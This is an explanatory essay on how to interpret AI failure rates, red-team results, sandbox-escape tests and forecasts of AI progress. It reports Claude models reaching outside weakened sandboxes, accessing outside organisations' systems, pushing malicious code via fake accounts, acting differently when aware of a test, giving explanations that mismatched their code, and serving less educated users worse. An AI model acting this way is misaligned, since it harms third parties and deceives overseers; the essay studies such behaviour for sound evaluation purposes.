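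Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, and red-team attempts often aren't. If one prompt in 1,000 always breaks the chatbot and the others never do, the average rate is still 0.1%, but a team that tries 50 prompts 100 times each has only about a 5% chance of finding a break, not 99.3%. Similarly, 300 clean trials made up of 30 prompts repeated ten times might rule out only rates above about 10%. A skilled red-teamer who learns from each attempt can have a higher chance of finding a break than the calculation gives, because later attempts are more likely to work.

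The rule of three also applies only to the kind of request the testers tried, so 300 answers in English without a failure don't bound the failure rate in Welsh.

### Attempts, testers, scenarios and real use

Suppose 50 testers each make 100 attempts to break an AI system, spread over ten scenarios, and 5 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. If four different testers made the successful attempts, in three of the scenarios, the failure rate is 0.1% per attempt, 8% per tester and 30% per scenario. All three figures are correct, and a journalist could put any of them in a headline.

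The failure rate in real use differs from all of these figures because it also depends on how often people make such requests. If one real request in 10,000 resembles the testers' attempts, and those requests work equally often, the chatbot will break its rules about once in ten million requests. That rate is the relevant one for someone who wants help with a letter. The 99.3% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is more relevant to a company worried about a single determined attacker, who may be able to try that many times.

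Published figures for Anthropic's Claude models vary even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be from 11% to 35%.

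Anthropic also reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, and its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that these took place in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

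AISI's rate is almost 5,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates don't conflict. AISI deliberately switched on internet access, while in Anthropic's incidents someone connected the test to the internet by mistake. The AISI runs all used one model, and affecting real people is a broader category than breaking into a system. Both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, so neither rate applies to an ordinary subscriber.

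Anthropic later found a fourth incident and extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. That works out to about one incident per 120 million transcripts. A critic who quotes the 21% and a company that quotes one in 120 million would both be using real counts.

#### What the sandbox results depend on

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in which it deliberately weakened the sandboxes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that in one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

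*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another test, in which agents received routine tasks in weakened sandboxes with something useful just outside. The newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. But in just 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. A writer could honestly report either that these models leave their sandbox in up to 32% of these scenarios or that they misbehave in less than 2%.

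These percentages all apply only when the sandbox has a hole, there is something tempting outside it, and the product's usual safeguards are off. They also depend on how the testers wrote the instructions. According to Faisal, some instructions gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. When the testers removed that text, five of the six models reached outside the sandbox 23 to 26 percentage points less often. When they instead added a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules, every model did so 68% to 96% less often.

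The comparison between models is more informative than any single model's rate, because every model faced the same scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material about 13 times as often as Mythos 5.2, a gap far too large to be chance. To estimate either model's rate in real use, we would need to know how often working agents meet a comparable loophole and temptation. If that happened in one job in 10,000, Mythos 5 would use outside material in about 39 jobs per million and Mythos 5.2 in about 3, assuming they behaved at work as they did in the test.

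Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, taken to complete the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. But a completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk, about 5% of jobs with 500 completions would include such an action. An engineer who supervises long jobs could therefore see the problem regularly, while someone who asks single questions might never see it.

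### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Companies test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, but users send it billions after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate what will go wrong at the larger scale from a test in which nothing went wrong.

They start from the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it by sampling many answers, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

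1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

When every *p* is 0.1% and there are 5,000 prompts, the result is again 99.3%. But *p* varies enormously across real prompts, and much of the risk often comes from the few worst ones. A larger deployment includes more prompts, so its worst prompt is likely to be worse than any in the test.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises fairly regularly as the set grows. Its negative logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The table gives an invented example in which testers have measured 1,000 prompts.

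| Worst prompt in every | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The number of zeros in the measured rows halves each time, from 8 to 4 to 2, and the forecast continues the pattern to 1 and then 0.5. If the testers had taken one answer to each of their 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. With 100,000 prompts of the same kind, they should expect several failures.

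The method transforms the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test to −log(−log *p*), plots them against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and fits a straight line to them. The researchers justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima.

One forecasting method used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would be. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst.

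An error of a factor of ten would be unacceptable in a measurement of the average failure rate, but it is quite good in an estimate for a failure that never appeared in the test, because the rule of three would give only an upper limit. A company can also use the estimate to predict roughly when to expect the first failure, which is more useful than knowing that 1,000 answers were fine.

However, the forecasts depend on just ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. The largest deployment in the experiments was a few hundred thousand prompts, and extending the line to billions assumes it stays straight. The models were 2024 versions of Claude. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test and deployment prompts were of the same kind, but real prompts will become less like the tested ones as attackers change their approach when something fails and ordinary users find new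 uses for a model.

Testers can instead search directly for the worst prompt, as many red-teamers do. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

All of these calculations treat a failure as a property of the model and the prompt, but many AI products also give the model information about the user. Claude Code, for example, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text that the model reads. Two people who type the same words may therefore be testing slightly different systems.

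In an August 2026 study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks on behalf of 280 users. A quarter of these were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were invented people at the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

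Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower on average for the well-known AI people than for ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were lower by 0.11 points out of 10. The shifts were in the same direction but smaller for invented employees of the same organisations, so the employer seems to explain only part of the effect.

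These averages are too small to notice in ordinary use, but the shifts were much larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about language models, it treated such requests as suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. On this one kind of request, a prominent critic would have found Claude less helpful than an Anthropic employee did, even if they both behaved the same way.

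The pattern extends beyond Claude. Askell's name lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the names with the largest effect seem to vary by model. In a full repeat with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, produced the largest shift, and Askell's ranked 45th. Zhong and colleagues found that the models mentioned the user in their written reasoning in only 0.84% of the main trials, so testers who read the reasoning would rarely discover the effect.

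The experiment measured models' claims about their own abilities, not whether they solved the problems, so it doesn't show that AI researchers get better or worse answers than other people. It does give testers a good reason not to use their own accounts, and a reason to doubt that tests with made-up names show how a model responds to real public figures.

#### Worse answers for some users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography placed before the question. Some biographies described people with little education or poor English.

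With no user biography, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of 1,000 science questions correctly. The figure was 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. For the less educated Iranian, the odds of not getting a correct answer were almost ten times as high as with no biography. This gap is bigger than the differences between judges in the experiments on identical outputs, and close to the factor of 12 in the imaginary reviewer's filter. Some of the loss came from refusals. Across the experiments, Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

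The other two models complicate this result. GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions hardly changed in the same comparison. Llama 3, a small open model, did much worse on them with any of the four biographies, even the highly educated American's, than with none. On questions about common misconceptions, it did better with some of the less educated biographies than with none. All three models are now old, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their poor education. The study shows that a model can serve some users much worse than others, but not how large the gap is today.

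If the gap persists, complaints may not reveal it. A refusal is obvious, but someone who asks a science question because they don't know the answer is unlikely to notice a wrong one. A well-educated tester might never receive the wrong answer.

#### Blank tests and lived-in accounts

Researchers usually test a model with no memory of earlier conversations, while people use accounts that may store facts about them. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They then gave the same prompts to the same models through the companies' APIs, with no user history.

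Answers varied more in people's own accounts than in blank tests. When Wang and colleagues asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers in the blank tests but only 35% of those from personal accounts. People may want recommendations that suit them, so that difference isn't a failure. But on one medical question with a single correct answer, the answers from personal accounts included all four options.

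The researchers used only four questions with right answers, and chose ones that the models already answered inconsistently. The study therefore can't show whether a model is less accurate overall in people's own accounts, or by how much. The apps may also differ from the programming interfaces in ways unrelated to memory.

To test more questions, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users and gave the models 514 questions from a standard exam. Scores varied across the simulated users by roughly as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. So two people could disagree about which of several leading models is best because their histories with the models differ.

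Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark.

### A safe system or a search that missed

When testers find no failures, either the system is safe or they didn't look in the right way. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the search was more likely to find a problem if there was one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to 17% if the search would catch such a flaw 80% of the time, but only to 44% if it would catch the flaw 20% of the time.

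Anthropic wanted to disclose incidents from its cybersecurity tests quickly, so it had AI agents search for the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR as an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident that the July announcement had not included.

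A wider search followed. A first scan checked the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing a search. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these incidents, so they may be easier to spot than any that remain. And because all four took place in tests built by the same partner, the 481 million transcripts contain far fewer independent chances for something to go wrong than their number suggests.

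Testers can measure a search more thoroughly if they have many known problems for it to find. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those rates probably overstate both models' ability, since somebody had already found every flaw on the list. According to Anthropic, a security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos discovered were missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Before Mythos, people could easily have taken the other models' failure to report problems in that code as evidence that it was safe.

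Testers can also dismiss evidence that their own tests turn up. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 for cheating, the rate was close to zero on almost every test. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the model's explanations looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the flags were false alarms. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code, and the difference mattered.

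XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether its successors did better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. In 43% of transcripts from its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped at least one choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we can't use the 43% figure to judge how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test would carry over to real work. If better training caused the whole drop, a similar one should appear in the monitoring of ordinary jobs, where models have less reason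 to suspect a test.

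## Forecasts of AI progress by people in different roles

Much of the public argument about AI is about future systems, which have no test results or usage records yet. People usually forecast what these systems will do by extending what they have seen so far, so the errors their role leads them to make about current systems carry over into their forecasts.

### Errors about level and errors about pace

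A simple forecast requires estimates of how good the best AI systems are now and how fast they are improving. METR's time horizon provides both. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's older estimate was that the horizon doubled every 7 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

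If the horizon is now *L*, the target is *T* and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*T* ÷ *L*)

Suppose the target is 64 times today's level, or six doublings away. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, reaching it takes 21.6 months. Someone who thinks today's systems are a quarter as capable as they are will count eight doublings and forecast 28.8 months, 7.2 months too long. Someone who judges today's level correctly but thinks each doubling takes 7 months will forecast 42 months, 20.4 months too long.

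The error about level adds 7.2 months to a forecast, however distant the target is. The error about pace adds 3.4 months for every doubling, so it is larger from the third doubling onwards. A person who makes both errors will forecast 56 months.

If a person last tried AI 18 months ago and assumes nothing has changed since, their forecast will be 18 months too late, even if they have the right pace of progress. But they have probably used only one generation of models, so they can't estimate the pace from experience. If they conclude that AI isn't improving at all, the formula gives no date. A reviewer who receives mostly failures can get the pace wrong even if they work with the newest systems every day, because the filter makes a large fall in the failure rate look modest.

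Requiring a higher success rate mostly lowers an observer's estimate of what AI can do now, rather than of how fast it is improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's results and takes the model's time horizon to be the task length at which the curve predicts 50% or 80% success. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who requires 80% success would therefore put GPT-5's horizon at less than a fifth of the length that someone who accepts 50% would. At the current pace of progress, that puts their forecasts about nine months apart, and the gap should stay about the same because METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

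METR's own measurements give the pace of AI progress more precisely than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error in level would shift a forecast by 4.3 months, while a 10% error in pace would shift it by only 2.2 months over six doublings. Pace matters more in public arguments because people's beliefs about it differ by much more than 10%. The doubling time might also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

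Doublings of AI time horizons also aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People who formed their sense of the pace of progress while horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes would expect later doublings too soon.

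### What the expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At its launch in 2025, the panel's experts were prominent people from four fields: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments on world events, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in previous research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but this doesn't correct for their interest in AI, so they may well know more about it than most Americans.

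The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports all three groups' forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the doubling times they imply. The doubling times assume that the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

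| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year AI reaches 80% on tasks of eight hours or more | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

The groups' forecasts for 2026 are nearly the same, but their dates for eight-hour tasks differ by up to nine years. Almost all of that gap comes from differences in how fast they expect AI to progress. The experts' median forecasts for 2026 and for eight-hour tasks are consistent only if doubling becomes nearly five times slower at the start of 2027.

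Perhaps few individual experts believe that, since the medians come from separate questions and can reflect different people's answers. The eight-hour question is also somewhat stricter, because it covers tasks of eight hours *or more*. But these points seem too small to explain the gap between 7 and 34 months.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would pass the experts' and superforecasters' medians within three weeks and reach eight hours in early October 2026. Even if it doubled every 7 months, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. These dates are projections, but unless progress nearly stopped in May, all three groups' forecasts for 2026 were too low, and 2030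 looks late for an eight-hour horizon. METR's more widely quoted 50% horizons are several times longer, so comparing them with these forecasts would overstate the panel's error.

#### How the groups changed their minds

In the panel's 2025 surveys, superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in 26% of comparable forecasts and more in only 4%. By spring 2026, though, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century, was also slightly earlier, at 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. The institute defined AGI as a system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

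The institute also asked people twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Most superforecasters don't work in AI, so career interests probably don't explain their larger shift. However, they started below the experts, which left them more room to rise, and their average was still slightly lower afterwards.

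The AGI forecasts partly depend on what the panel will accept as AGI, because the question asks whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. An earlier question asked experts to predict what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute at first reported this as the probability of that scenario, but corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who is guessing.

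#### Economists and AI specialists

The panel's 2025 surveys found little sign that economists doubt AI more than other experts do, or that AI company staff believe in it more, though both groups have that reputation. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, and 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

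The clearer divide was between experts and the public. The median expert expected people to use generative AI for 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Yet experts expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. So a person can expect rapid adoption without expecting mass unemployment, and readers can infer little from a jobs forecast about how capable the forecaster thinks AI is.

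### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, with rewards for accurate forecasts. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

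Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

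| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so it may be fairer to count them as one surprise, which would favour the specialists' view by about 3 to 1.

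Specialists' better results on AI don't establish that they understood it better than superforecasters, because they may simply be more optimistic about technology. They expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but on the climate questions their forecasts were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

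Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant over all 38 questions. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, though the no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

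Participants' accuracy about 2025 was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmarks therefore gives us little reason to trust someone's forecast for the end of the century.

#### Forecasts that were too fast

People close to the field have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid progress whose lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. A commenter replying to tdo read the scenario's fastest curve as reaching an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. The actual figure was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

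The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. If those arguments had been right, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over 2 hours that month. Progress had still sped up. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon's doubling time was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

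In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, expected the longest 50% horizon to grow from about 5 hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Within two months of her forecast, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called it much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she also based her revision on agents having built a web browser and a C compiler.

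METR reported in November that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). If that means 40 hours, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is well short of the 100 hours she expected in March. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed, and METR's older ones couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

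Her revised forecast may still have had the right pace. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, close to METR's 3.6. But at METR's pace, a horizon of 40 hours implies only about 7 hours in February, instead of 12. If that is right, the error was mostly in the starting horizon, which can easily matter more than pace in a forecast for the same year.

### Do laboratory staff see further?

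Employees of AI labs use models that nobody outside the company can try. They also know how the latest training runs are going and how much computing power their company has ordered. At least some of this probably helps them forecast AI progress.

However, using an unreleased model mainly gives insiders a better view of current capability, and that advantage is limited to the model's lead over public ones. Suppose the best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon would be about three times as long, which would surprise anyone who saw it. But an outsider who forecasts from the public model would be only six months late.

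A six-month lead therefore can't explain why one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2050. It also can't explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public over what AI will do by 2030, especially as the two groups largely agreed about current abilities. Insiders would need to know something about the future pace of progress to justify forecasts that differ by decades. They could learn from a recent run of unreleased models whether progress is speeding up, but they couldn't learn much about the 2030s.

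The panel is only a weak test of whether insiders forecast differently. Its industry group's forecasts didn't stand out from those of economists or academics, but only 20 of that group's 76 members worked at one of five leading AI companies when the panel launched. If all 20 forecast very early dates, the group's median might barely move. The institute could score those 20 separately as questions resolve, although it would need many questions to learn much from so few people.

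Company leaders have made much bolder forecasts than the panel. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was still 2050, so its experts evidently didn't think this had happened. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast still has a year left to come true. These leaders raise money from investors who hope such forecasts are right, but like Anthropic's staff, they may have held their beliefs before they took their jobs.

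Outsiders also have interests that can bias their judgment. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's account of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is far more cautious than the summary. That may be true, but Good Judgment has a commercial reason to want it to be.

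#### Insiders' reports about their own work

In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the goal "according to our measurements". This is some evidence that insiders forecast well, but it is limited because OpenAI chose the definition, did the work and judged the result, whereas most forecasters can't influence the outcome. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

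OpenAI's November report is more persuasive because a company has little reason to invent unflattering results. According to Faisal, OpenAI found that its models do worse on the tasks its own employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these internal data, and similar data from Google, to argue that well-known forecasts of AI progress are far too fast. Faisal reports that, by Naam's calculations, the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR didn't measure those extrapolated horizons; Naam reconstructed them from a combined benchmark score.

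If the ratio stayed at 33, real work at OpenAI would stay about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's tasks will get steadily worse at predicting when AI can take over real research.

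The slow growth may partly come from researchers giving better models harder work, as Claude's users may also do. Naam also considers the objection that some tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

Outsiders can't yet settle the question with data from Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal evidence there, but the company redacted most of what they found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To measure the pace of AI progress on real work, a laboratory would have to keep a fixed set of its researchers' past tasks, remove the ones nobody could do, and give the same set to each new model.

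## Methods for correcting an observer's sample

The reviewer who found failures in 39% of the cases colleagues sent could have calculated the true rate of 5%, but only by knowing how the colleagues chose those cases. Statisticians also have methods for observers who know less about the selection, but these methods give less precise answers.

### Reversing a known filter

Filtering multiplies the true odds of failure by the chance of seeing a failure divided by the chance of seeing a success. Dividing the observed odds by this ratio recovers the true odds. The reviewer saw 60 failures and 95 successes, for odds of 0.63. Dividing by the reviewer's ratio of 12 gives 0.053, or 1 to 19, which is a failure rate of 5%.

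Few reviewers know their ratio, but they can measure it. Suppose a manager slips 20 faulty outputs and 200 sound ones into the colleagues' work, and the colleagues pass on 12 of the faulty ones (60%) and 10 of the sound ones (5%), a ratio of 12. With such small counts, the real ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 24. If the true ratio is 12, using 6 gives an estimate of 9.5% and using 24 gives 2.6%, both much closer to the truth than 39%.

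An observer who sees every output but misjudges some can make a similar correction. If *d* is the share of failures they notice and *f* is the share of good outputs they mistake for failures, then

true failure rate = (failure rate they counted − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

The user who noticed 30% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of good outputs counted a failure rate of 3.4%. The formula corrects this to (3.4 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or 5%. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the user believed they wrongly flagged 3% of good outputs, they would get 1.5%, and if they believed it was 1%, they would get 8.3%.

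### Weighting by the chance of a check

A company that chooses which outputs to audit can record each output's chance of being selected and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month, and auditors check every answer that drew a complaint, a tenth of the remaining long answers, and a hundredth of the rest.

| Kind of answer | Answers given | Chance of a check | Failures found | Each one stands for | Estimated failures |
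| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew a complaint | 200 | 1 in 1 | 120 of 200 | 1 | 120 |
| Other long answers | 1,800 | 1 in 10 | 18 of 180 | 10 | 180 |
| The rest | 8,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 of 80 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 140 of 460 | | 500 |

The auditors found failures in 30% of the answers they checked, but weighting each checked answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection gives an estimated failure rate of 5% for all answers. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. The auditors need to know only the selection chances, which they set themselves, and not how much more likely they were to see a failure than a success.

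Weighting also magnifies chance error. Two failures among the routine answers account for 200 of the estimated 500, but with only 80 checks, the real number of routine failures could be from about 25 to 700. That would put the overall rate between 3% and 10%. Weighting also can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection, such as those from conversations in a language that none of the auditors read.

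### When people check mainly what looks wrong

Most people check an AI's answer only when something about it seems off, which makes them overrate their own ability to spot errors. Suppose someone gets 1,000 answers and 100 look suspicious. They check all 100 and find 40 errors. They also check 90 of the other 900 and find 3 errors. Because 40 of the 43 errors they found had looked suspicious, they may think they spot 93% of errors.

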